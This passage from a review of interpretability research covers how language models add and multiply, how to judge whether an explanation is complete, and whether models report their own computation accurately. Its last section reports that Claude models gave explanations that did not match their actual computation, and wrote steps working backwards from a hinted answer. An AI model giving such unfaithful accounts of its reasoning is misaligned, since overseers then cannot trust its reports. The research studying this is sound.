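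The same kind of swap had the opposite result in Gemma 2 9B. *The Lookahead Limitation* copied the tens neurons' activity from 347+482, where adding the tens digits produces a carry, into 347+231 while the model was writing the hundreds digit. The probability of the original digit, 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8.

The tokenisers may explain the difference. Llama writes all three digits at once, so it needs its tens neurons to produce a tens digit. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so when it writes the hundreds digit, the tens column matters only because it may produce a carry. The two models may compute similar things and use them differently.

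Attention heads could supply some of the missing carries. Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* that a few heads in the middle layers of Mistral 7B control the carry, with different heads for carries of different lengths. They attribute the model's failures on long sums to these heads not covering the whole number. By intervening in the model's computation, they raised its accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%, but it still got most of them wrong.

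### The carry as a continuous quantity

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Shape of Addition* that models estimate a carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down, whereas in the lookahead account a model either knows the carry or guesses it. They studied Qwen3-4B, an open 36-layer model that reads and writes numbers digit by digit, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. With three numbers, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2.

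They define the carry potential of a column as the combined value of everything to its right, measured in units of that column:

$$\Phi_p=\sum_{j\ge1}\frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}$$

Here *r* is the total of a column's digits without carries, and *j* counts the columns to the right. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. In 123+392+136, the tens column totals 14 and the units column 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is 1.4+0.11=1.51, so the carry is 1. The digits in the hundreds column add up to 5, so the carry makes the hundreds digit 6, and the answer is 651.

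In their noisy-threshold model, the network has only an imprecise estimate of Φ. The error in the estimate follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A wrong carry results when this error pushes the estimate past a whole number, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{error}\mid\Phi)=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The first term covers carries that are too small and the second covers those that are too large. The formula predicts many errors when Φ is close to a whole number and almost none halfway between two. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-4B's answers. The curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate, with σ at about 0.05. They fitted it only to digits that were wrong by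 one, but these made up 93% of the errors at the position they studied most.

Some short sums show what a σ of 0.05 means:

| Sum | Φ for the hundreds | Correct carry | Predicted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123+392+136 | 1.51 | 1 | Practically none |
| 147+246 | 0.93 | 0 | 8% |
| 147+256 | 1.03 | 1 | 27% |
| 147+252 | 0.99 | 0 | 42% |

The value of σ comes from much longer sums, so these figures illustrate the formula and don't predict how often Qwen3-4B gets these four sums wrong.

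The formula can also explain why lookahead seems to stop after about one digit. Raising the total of the next column by 1 changes Φ by 0.1, which is twice σ and so easy to detect despite the noise. Raising the total of the column after that by 1 changes Φ by only 0.01, a fifth of σ, which the noise mostly hides.

This fits the partial influence of the units column in the lookahead test. With a σ of 0.05 and random digits, the noisy-threshold model predicts that when the tens total 9, the first digit will be correct in 69% of sums where the units send a carry and 76% where they don't. Gemma 2 2B scored 68% and 75%. The match is this close partly by luck, since σ comes from a different language model and task, and Gemma 2 9B did much better. But unlike strict one-digit lookahead, the noisy-threshold model predicts scores that are better than guessing but below 100%.

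The noise increases with the number of addends, with a fitted σ of 0.12 for four addends and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the formula predicts an error rate of about 5% even when Φ is exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Wen and colleagues suggest that attention is less precise when it has to combine more information, but they didn't isolate the cause. The error pattern also appeared in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B.

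They also examined networks that Quirke, Neo and Barez had trained only on arithmetic. A partly trained network had the same peaks in its error rate near whole numbers. In a fully trained one, the internal states for different digits formed more clearly separated clusters. More training may therefore sharpen the thresholds, in which case the noise isn't a fixed limit of transformers.

### The geometry, and the order of the layers

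*The Shape of Addition* maps the vectors in Qwen3-4B's final layer in two dimensions. They form ten clusters, one for each digit the model is about to write. Within each cluster, the vectors separate into bands according to the correct carry. Vectors from columns with the same total lie along a path that runs through neighbouring clusters as the carry increases. For columns that total 1, the path runs from the cluster for 1 to the cluster for 2 and then 3. The vectors for most wrong answers lie between two clusters.

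Such maps can distort distances, so the researchers also checked the order along these paths in the model's original 2,560 dimensions. They then pushed vectors from one cluster toward the next. In their example, the model had wrongly written 5 instead of 4, and a push of only about 0.1 to the vector produced the right digit. Vectors well inside a cluster needed a push of about 0.5.

This shows that the errors lie close to a boundary, but it is weak evidence of how the model adds. The final layer's output is used directly to choose the next token, so moving that output from the cluster for 5 towards the cluster for 4 should favour 4 however the model arrived at either digit.

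Probes at each layer can barely detect column totals and answer digits until layer 24, where both suddenly become much easier to read. The estimate of the carry potential improves at the same layer, while information about the carry itself rises and falls in the layers before. Column totals and carries therefore seem to become available at about the same time, and the probes don't show the model adding the columns first and then working out the carries, as in the school method.

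Carry information rises most sharply at the attention blocks, and the MLPs mostly follow. This agrees with the carry heads that Peixu and colleagues found in Mistral. It also fits the mathematics, because Φ is a weighted sum over columns and attention computes weighted sums. But if a single head computed Φ, its weights would have to fall by a factor of ten from column to column, and nobody has yet found heads that do this.

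### Recovering the right digit from a wrong answer

When Qwen3-4B writes a wrong digit, its final layer may still contain enough information to find the right one. A probe for the correct digit was right 94.85% of the time, but this figure comes mostly from digits that the model also got right. When Wen and colleagues replaced the model's output with a probe's prediction, they corrected only 31.73% of its wrong digits. (A later section asks whether a model knows an answer that only a probe can extract.)

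The column total survives better. On a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a probe identified the exact total, from 0 to 27, in 89.35% of cases. This supports the view that most errors come from the carry. The researchers therefore built a correction method that reads the two quantities separately:

1. One probe reads the last digit of the column total, and another estimates Φ.
2. The method lists the carries that are plausible if the estimate of Φ is off by up to a tolerance.
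3. If the column total plus one of these carries gives the digit the model chose, the method keeps that digit.
4. Otherwise, it replaces the digit with the one that follows from the column total and the rounded-down estimate of Φ.

Suppose the probes read a column total of 5 and a Φ of 1.51, while the model is about to write 7. With a tolerance of 0.1, the only plausible carry is 1, so the method changes the 7 to 6. If the estimate of Φ were 1.95, a carry of 2 would also be plausible, and the method would keep the 7.

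| Method | Digits correct | Wrong digits corrected | Right digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 86.26% | | |
| Probe for the correct digit | 89.13% | 31.73% | 97.65% |
| Two probes, no tolerance | 87.27% | 44.39% | 94.07% |
| Two probes, tolerance of 0.1 | 89.56% | 30.46% | 98.13% |

The best version raised the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%, a modest gain and hardly better than using a single probe for the correct digit. On Qwen3-8B, the single probe did slightly better. The correction method therefore shows that some of the information survives, but it isn't strong evidence for the geometry.

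A further experiment gives better evidence about where the errors come from. With no tolerance and a probe for the carry itself, the method got 86.7% of the digits right. Supplying the true column total raised this to 90.5%, while supplying the true carry raised it to 96.0%. So the carry is the weaker of the two signals, at least for these probes.

### The errors of stronger models

An explanation of carries should also predict which sums other models get wrong. Bie and colleagues collected data that can test this by asking stronger models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits, and they found two main kinds of error. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10, counting any carry the column receives. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways, and at least the first six digits of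 its answer match the shifted sum.

These two kinds of error made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while Gemini and GPT-5 mainly misaligned the numbers.

The close carry errors fit the noisy-threshold model well. When a column totals 9, Φ for the column on its left is between 0.9 and 1, and when it totals 10, Φ is between 1 and 1.1. Close carries are therefore exactly the cases where Φ is within 0.1 of the threshold, and the language model got the carry wrong far more often in these cases than in any others.

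Bie and colleagues also tested whether one such error makes another more likely. If a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting through *n* of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If *p* were 2%, a model could get only 74% of such sums right. The researchers took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of these carries each model got right before its first carry error. The results were often close to the formula's predictions, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

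A constant *p* could still fit the noisy-threshold model, even though the risk in that model depends on the exact value of Φ. With a σ of 0.05, the risk is 50% when Φ is 1.00 but less than 4% when it is 1.09. With random digits, these differences would average out, and each close carry would seem about equally risky. Sorting the close carries by the column further to the right would distinguish the two accounts, but Bie and colleagues don't report doing this.

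Explanations of carries do not cover misalignment, a separate problem in which a model can add every column correctly but combine the wrong columns. When Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o shifted a number, they usually did so by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models shifted it by one, which matches the number of digits in their tokens. GPT-5, which also uses tokens of up to three digits, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which left no shorter token at the end.

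The comparison with Qwen3-4B is weakened because Bie and colleagues don't say whether they switched off hidden reasoning, so some of the errors may have occurred in written working. These older models' error rates don't describe the strongest models of late 2026.

### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

Long multiplication requires the model to combine many more pairs of digits than addition does. In Qiu and colleagues' test, GPT-4, now an old model, got all its five-digit additions right but only 5% of its five-digit multiplications. Bai, Pres and colleagues investigated the difficulty in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) by training small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. The networks read and wrote all numbers with the units first, so writing direction was not the problem.

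Number the digits of the two factors *a* and *b* from the right, starting with 0. Digit *k* of the product then follows from

$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j,\qquad \hat c_k=s_k+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\lfloor\hat c_k/10\rfloor$$

where *r* is the carry. For 8331×5015, the thousands digit needs four products: 8×5, 3×1, 3×0 and 1×5. They add up to 48, and the carry from the hundreds makes 49, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 4. That first carry depends in turn on the products further to the right. The middle digits therefore depend on many pairs of digits spread across both numbers.

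After ordinary training, a two-layer network with four heads per layer got less than 1% of the answers completely right, though about 81% of the individual digits were correct. A 12-layer network did no better. Both networks first learned the last two digits and the first digit, then the hundreds digit, but never the four digits in between. When the researchers changed one digit of a factor, the scores for the middle digits of the answer didn't change as they should have. Training had produced a partial solution that ignored some of the necessary digits.

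The same small network succeeded when trained with implicit chain-of-thought. At first, its training examples included the written working, with partial products and running sums. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens of this working, until only the factors and the answer remained. After 13 passes, the network got 100% of the test problems right without writing any steps.

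Bai and colleagues then examined how the network did this. At each position, each head in the first layer attends to one pair of digits, such as the 3 and the 5 that the network has to multiply, and stores information about the pair there. When the network writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that store information about the relevant pairs. For the hundreds digit, one of these heads reads from positions with information about three pairs whose products belong in the hundreds column. Other positions supply information about pairs needed for the carry. The two layers form a tree that connects each answer digit to the pairs used to compute it.

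What the first layer stores isn't yet a product. With fixed attention, a head's output is a weighted sum of one vector for each digit:

$$\alpha A_i+(1-\alpha)B_j$$

This sum can identify the pair of digits, but the network still has to multiply them in a nonlinear step. Bai and colleagues refer to cached products, but they explain in detail only how the network collects the digits. It is less clear where the network multiplies them to get 40 or 15.

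They did find a familiar structure in the digits. Waves with periods of 10, 5 and 2 fit the final layer almost perfectly, with a median *R*² of 0.99. The digits form two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd. The network that failed showed no obvious pattern in this layer. The fit of 0.84 for the digit embeddings is less impressive, because a constant and five waves would explain over half the variance of ten random values.

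To test their diagnosis, the researchers trained a new network without any written working. They added a second goal, which was to predict the running total *ĉ* from the output of two attention heads at each answer digit:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\rm LM}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac18\sum_{k=0}^{7}(z_k^h-\hat c_k)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, *z* is a head's prediction of the total, and λ sets the weight of the second term. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. It developed a similar tree, along with one head that attended at once to all the digits needed for each answer digit. So a small transformer has enough capacity for the task, but ordinary training fails to find the solution. This fix requires someone to know the right intermediate result and supply it during training.

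Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication itself does not require distant digits to interact. Wei arranges the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid. A small network then repeatedly updates each cell using only its immediate neighbours, moving the products into the correct columns and passing on carries. The network has 321 weights and was trained on numbers of two to six binary digits, but it correctly multiplied every tested pair of numbers with up to 4,096 binary digits.

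The grid makes the task much easier because it supplies the products and their arrangement in advance. The network also needs about as many updates as the numbers have digits, 4,106 for the longest ones. A transformer, by contrast, has a fixed number of layers for each token it writes. Transformers that Wei trained on the same grid learned each step but failed when they had to repeat the steps on larger grids. The difficulty therefore depends on both the layout and the network, as Wei argues. But a language model receives numbers as a line of text, and the diagnosis by Bai and colleagues still holds for that layout.

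## Judging whether an explanation is complete

The explanations of addition described so far are hard to compare because each team measured success differently. A complete explanation should pass five tests. It should reproduce the model's right answers, predict its wrong ones, and predict the results of interventions that researchers did not use to develop it. It should also cover every step from the prompt to the answer and state which sums and models it applies to. A weak explanation can seem to pass any of these tests.

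### Right answers and wrong ones

Llama 3.1 8B gets nearly all two-digit sums right, and GPT-J gets most of them right. Predicting that they will give the correct sum therefore matches most of their answers, but it doesn't explain how they add. An explanation's agreement with a model's answers is informative only when it exceeds this baseline.

Researchers often score circuits only on prompts that the model got right, so the score covers only the model's successes. Nikankin and colleagues did this with 100 prompts per operator, and a sample of that size can also miss a circuit's rare failures. If a circuit fails on 1% of sums, there is a 37% chance that 100 random sums include none of those failures.

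Averages can hide larger failures. Suppose a circuit handles every two-digit sum except those in which both numbers are 70 or more. These are only 900 of the 10,000 sums, so the circuit scores 91% even though it can't add two large numbers. Similarly, the 28 adding neurons in Llama 3.1 8B score 86% overall, with most errors on sums of two large numbers. Separate scores for small and large numbers, and for sums with and without carries, would expose such gaps.

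GPT-J gets 1,950 of the two-digit sums wrong. A complete explanation would identify those sums and the answers GPT-J gives instead. The Clock account offers a reason why many of the wrong answers are off by 10, but it doesn't identify the sums. The noisy-threshold model of carries does better, because it correctly predicts that errors cluster where the digits add up to a number close to the threshold for carrying.

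Errors are easy to explain after the fact. A researcher could take a rule for addition and add GPT-J's 1,950 wrong answers as exceptions. This would match the model perfectly on the sums that were checked, but the list wouldn't help predict errors on any others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that follows an algorithm except on one input. By their definition, the network strictly implements the version with the exception built in. But they suggest that the simpler algorithm may explain more, partly because it lets us say that the network made an error.

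### Interventions that could have failed

Disrupting an important component nearly always makes the right answer less likely, so a drop in accuracy shows only that the component matters. A better test is to predict the new answer before changing the component. For example, replacing Haiku's 6+9 feature with the one for 9+9 changed the year it predicted from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

The choice of intervention can make a test of an explanation more likely to succeed. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also changed groups of features together and mostly checked whether later features rose or fell, although their graphs predict the size of each effect.

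They also ran broader checks. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the real model. In another check, they disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions, and the differences grew with each layer after that. The graphs therefore predict an intervention's immediate effects better than its effects many layers later, where the model produces its answer.

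### Missing steps

The largest transcoder for Haiku reproduces the MLPs' outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer research model. Such errors build up when the features replace the MLPs throughout a network. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only 50% of the time on tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

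The error nodes in an attribution graph make up for these errors, so the graph's exact agreement with Haiku's answer to 36+59 is no evidence that the explanation is right. Error nodes also have no inputs, so a researcher who traces a contribution back to one can go no further. In one example, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled text. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

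Freezing the attention patterns leaves another gap in the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the information came from the earlier "Sally", but not that an attention head found it by selecting the word that had followed "Aunt". This omission may not matter much for "36+59=", because the numbers are always in the same places. It matters more for the journal citation, where Haiku has to identify which numbers to add.

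The other accounts also have gaps. Nobody has isolated the operation that combines the two numbers in GPT-J, or explained how Llama turns 14 into February. Labels like "active when the result is between 150 and 180" can make such gaps hard to notice.

### A stated range

An account of "how language models add" may be based on a single model adding numbers below 100. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions might differ for models that read each digit separately.

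A mechanism found on one prompt may also not apply to similar ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku continues with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, although a feature for writing "during" should have been active every time. For addition, they avoided this problem by plotting each feature over all 10,000 two-digit sums, but they had no such complete set for longer numbers or for sums inside ordinary text.

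### Circuit tracing on a known mechanism

Researchers can check a method by using it on a mechanism they already understand. Goodfire's researchers tried this with GPT-2 Small in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 how that model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain MLP neurons raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of years before it.

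The Goodfire team trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and made an attribution graph for the sentence about 1711. They selected the features that most influenced the ten most likely answers, then measured which years each feature promoted for every possible starting year.

Circuit tracing found features that promote later years, without the separate experiments that the original discovery required. But the features matched the known neurons only loosely. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" strongly promoted years above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another affected the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. Some features promoted even numbers or multiples of 5, which has no obvious use in this task. One fairly influential feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what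 the task requires.

This result bears on the dispute about how Haiku adds. In GPT-2 Small, the known neurons apply a comparison across many starting years, but some of the transcoder's features look like entries in a table. Haiku's feature for 6+9 could also be a product of the method. The evidence is limited because the Goodfire team selected features using a single prompt and chose by hand which ones to present. They suggest that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

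### Several explanations for one network

A more basic problem is that different explanations can fit the same network equally well. Take a network that should answer 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, a function called XOR. Suppose it has four neurons and calculates the score

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

and answers 1 if the score is above 0.5.

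| Inputs | First two neurons only | Last two neurons only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher keeps only the first two neurons, finds that they still produce every correct answer, and concludes that the network checks for "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". Another finds the same with only the last two and concludes that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but each leaves out half of what the network does.

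Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases systematically. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit inside it and found 85 that gave perfect answers on their own. When they read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

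Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which offers some hope for language models because they use the same weights for many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

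The same problem may arise with addition in language models. If a model both remembers common sums and calculates with circles, either method might be enough for many two-digit sums. A team that keeps one and ablates the other could then report a circuit that is faithful but doesn't fully explain how the model adds. Removing the proposed circuit as well as isolating it helps detect this problem, and did so for the 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

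### When the map does the calculating

The swaps used in causal abstraction depend on a map from the network's vectors to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if this map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, for each possible answer, some internal state can produce it.

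A network that has memorised all two-digit sums and never works out a carry can still pass a test for the school method. In the test, a researcher tries to copy the missing carry from 31+52 into 36+59, which under the school method would change the answer from 95 to 85. An unrestricted map can identify both sums from their vectors, calculate that the answer should now be 85, and replace the vector for 36+59 with the one for 40+45. The network then looks up 85 and the test succeeds, even though the map did the school arithmetic.

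The paper's experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a language model reads about two people and must name the one who receives something. With a flexible enough map, swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in untrained models, which can't do the task.

Geiger and colleagues reply that a network implements an algorithm only if a map from a suitable class, such as rotations, reveals the algorithm's causal structure. They argue that the best way to choose which maps to allow is by how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict. This restriction still allows variables to be spread over many neurons. For example, one network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects within each pair were both the same or both different. Earlier work had found no sets of neurons that corresponded to the steps of the expected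 algorithm, but a rotation of the vectors revealed those steps. Geiger and colleagues also note that, as of 2025, nobody had found a pretrained language model with a causal variable that required a non-linear map.

They add three conditions for saying that part of a network represents something. The part must contain the information, the network must use that information for the task, and the part must be able to get it wrong. In the memorised table, the vector for 36+59 contains enough information to work out that there is a carry, but the network never uses the carry.

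Some results in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* support this reply. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. Linear maps fitted well only as the model learned the task. However, they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too can contribute part of the solution. The best way to guard against this is to test a map on cases unlike those it was trained on, as the swaps between calendar questions and plain sums did.

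### Explanations that yield proofs

The strictest standard is that an explanation should let us prove how accurate a model is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head, and no MLP. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. On average, the transformers are right 99.92% of the time.

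A computer can prove this figure by running all 16.8 million possible inputs. An explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it shows which cases don't need separate checks. Whatever the explanation doesn't cover, the proof must assume to be as harmful as possible. This is a much harsher test than ablation. The table gives some of the results:

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of operations |
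|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treats the paths through the network separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also groups numbers well below the largest | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplifies how attention depends on size | 31.6% | 2 million |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs rely on simplified descriptions and have to allow for everything those descriptions leave out. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.8, and ten small errors could each reduce that lead by up to 0.1. The errors would probably cancel in part, but a proof has to allow for a total reduction of 1.0, so it fails. Gross and colleagues regard this build-up of unexplained noise as the main obstacle, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice.

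For two-digit addition, running all 10,000 sums proves a model's accuracy without any explanation. Testing every sum is impossible for ten-digit numbers, so a proof would have to rely on the mechanism. Such a proof would be harder for a language model than for these small transformers, because errors could accumulate across its dozens of layers and much of its arithmetic takes place in MLPs, which the small transformers lack. The nearest equivalent for addition is the work of Yip and colleagues on modular addition, which showed how closely a layer of neurons approximates the exact formula.

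### How much explanation to aim for

Researchers disagree about whether to pursue complete explanations. Ameisen and colleagues describe their work as reverse engineering: they divide a network into parts, describe the parts, work out how they interact and test the result. They expect better methods and new case studies to advance each other. For the reasoning behind this approach, they cite *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), which has many contributors from companies and universities.

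Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic alternative, in which an explanation only has to predict a model's behaviour or help people control it. By that standard, two conflicting explanations can both be good enough. Their paper also cites evidence that finding and checking explanations is computationally hard, so researchers may never be able to narrow the candidates down to one.

Neel Nanda, who led the work explaining modular addition, has moved towards a more pragmatic approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. That same month, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks.

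How complete an explanation of arithmetic needs to be depends on its purpose. A partial explanation was enough to discover that Llama often computes the correct sum even when it names the wrong month, but it would not be enough to guarantee that a model adds correctly in untested cases.

The table below scores the main accounts, with the small modular-addition network for comparison. Haiku answered all 10,000 two-digit sums correctly, so the account based on its lookup features has not been tested on predicting errors.

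| Account | Right answers | Wrong answers | New interventions | Every step | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition in a small network | Yes | Almost none to predict | Yes | Nearly | All possible inputs |
| Heuristic neurons | Mostly | Weak | Partly | No | Mainly single-token numbers, four models |
| Clock account | Mostly, in GPT-J | Size of error only | Partly | No | Numbers below 100, three models |
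| Lookup features | Only with error nodes | None to predict | Partly | No | Mainly two-digit sums, Haiku |
| Shared adding neurons | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No | Sums and calendar questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Noisy carries | Partly | Mostly | Weak | No | Mainly sums of three ten-digit numbers, Qwen3-4B |

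## What the model can report and control about its own arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "95" to 36+59, and Lindsey and colleagues then asked it to explain briefly how it got that. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced how it had produced the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as for the sum on its own, with one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size. Haiku's explanation therefore described a different method from the one it had used.

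Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to a difference between how the model learns to explain addition and how it learns to add. It learns to explain addition by imitating its training text, which contains many explanations written by people who use the school method. It learns to add through weight adjustments that make right answers more likely, and no text describes the circuits that result. Anthropic is more cautious in its summary for general readers, writing only that the wrong explanation "may reflect" this difference.

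### What one conversation can establish

Haiku's explanation is partly right. The model has a feature for 6+9, which leads to an answer ending in 5, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1 or to the step 3+5+1=9.

A single case is enough to show that a model can misdescribe a calculation it performs correctly, but not how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues also didn't choose their examples at random. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. They report tracing the answer but not the words of the model's explanation, so their account of where the carried 1 in that explanation came from is a hypothesis.

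The question "How did you get that?" can be read as a request for either a description of the process or a justification of the answer. Someone who knows by heart that 36+59 is 95 might still reply with the school method to show that the answer is right. Haiku's reply could be such a justification rather than a failed attempt to describe its own processing.

Other examples from Anthropic, in which Claude wrote out its working, suggest that the accuracy of such explanations varies. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, the researchers found features representing the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no evidence of the calculation. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the suggested answer.

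### People's mistaken reports

People make similar mistakes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it.

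Nisbett and Wilson argued that people usually know the results of their mental processes but not the processes themselves. People who are asked for a reason give one that seems plausible and tends to match what an outsider would guess. Haiku's reply fits this description well, since anyone who went to school could have written it without seeing inside the model.

The comparison suggests testing whether a model's report contains anything an outsider couldn't have guessed, though it doesn't show that people and models go wrong for the same reason. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that this test is easier to run on models than on people, because a researcher can change a model's internal state directly and then ask the model about it.

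### Asking a model about a planted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's report about its own state as introspection. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Third, the model can't rely on inferring the state from text it has already written, because anyone reading that text could do the same. Fourth, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state before it reports it, so it isn't enough for the state to make the model say a particular word. Haiku's explanation fails the first condition. Even a model that did use the school method would fail the second if it would have given the same explanation whatever method it used.

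To test for reports that meet these conditions, Lindsey planted concepts in several Claude models. The vector for a word came from the residual stream on the prompt "Tell me about" that word, minus the average for other words. Lindsey then added it to the residual stream at one layer while the model answered a different question:

$$h' = h + s\,(h_{\rm word}-\bar h)$$

Here *s* is the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one. The model succeeded if it reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the concept.

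Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general push towards "yes" can't explain the result. Overall, versions of the models without the later training that turns them into assistants succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms.

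Another experiment resembles the stocking study more closely. Lindsey forced a random word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the word's concept into the model's processing of the earlier text, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the forced word had no such effect, so the model's answer depended on its earlier internal state.

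These results show that some of a model's reports are based on its internal states, but noticing and naming one unusual concept is much simpler than explaining a sum. To describe how it added 36 and 59, the model would have to report several states and how they combined.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Ferrara tested eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, on a simpler question still, which was whether their computation had changed at all. He altered the residual stream, an attention head or a feature in some runs and nothing in others. To score the answers, he used

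$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(g_{\rm changed}>g_{\rm unchanged})+\tfrac12P(g_{\rm changed}=g_{\rm unchanged})$$

where *g* is the strength of the model's report that something changed. A perfect detector scores 1. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0.5, because its reports always tie.

In the main set of trials, the models scored 0.5007, no better than guessing. Yet a linear probe on the activations detected whether Ferrara had intervened with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always gave the same yes-or-no answer but reported less confidence when he had intervened. As a check on the method, he also tested a model trained to report such changes, and it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. The activations therefore contained the information, and a model could learn to report it, but ordinary training hadn't taught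 these models to do so.

The Opus 4.1 results are compatible with the results from these models. Opus 4.1 is much more capable, and Lindsey mostly injected meaningful concepts. Random directions were harder for it to detect, and it reported them in only 9 of 100 trials even at a high strength. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), which asked models to identify the position of a change or answer "none", also found evidence of a stage between having the information and reporting it. It concludes that, before answering, the model regulates whether the information is expressed.

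### What makes a state reportable

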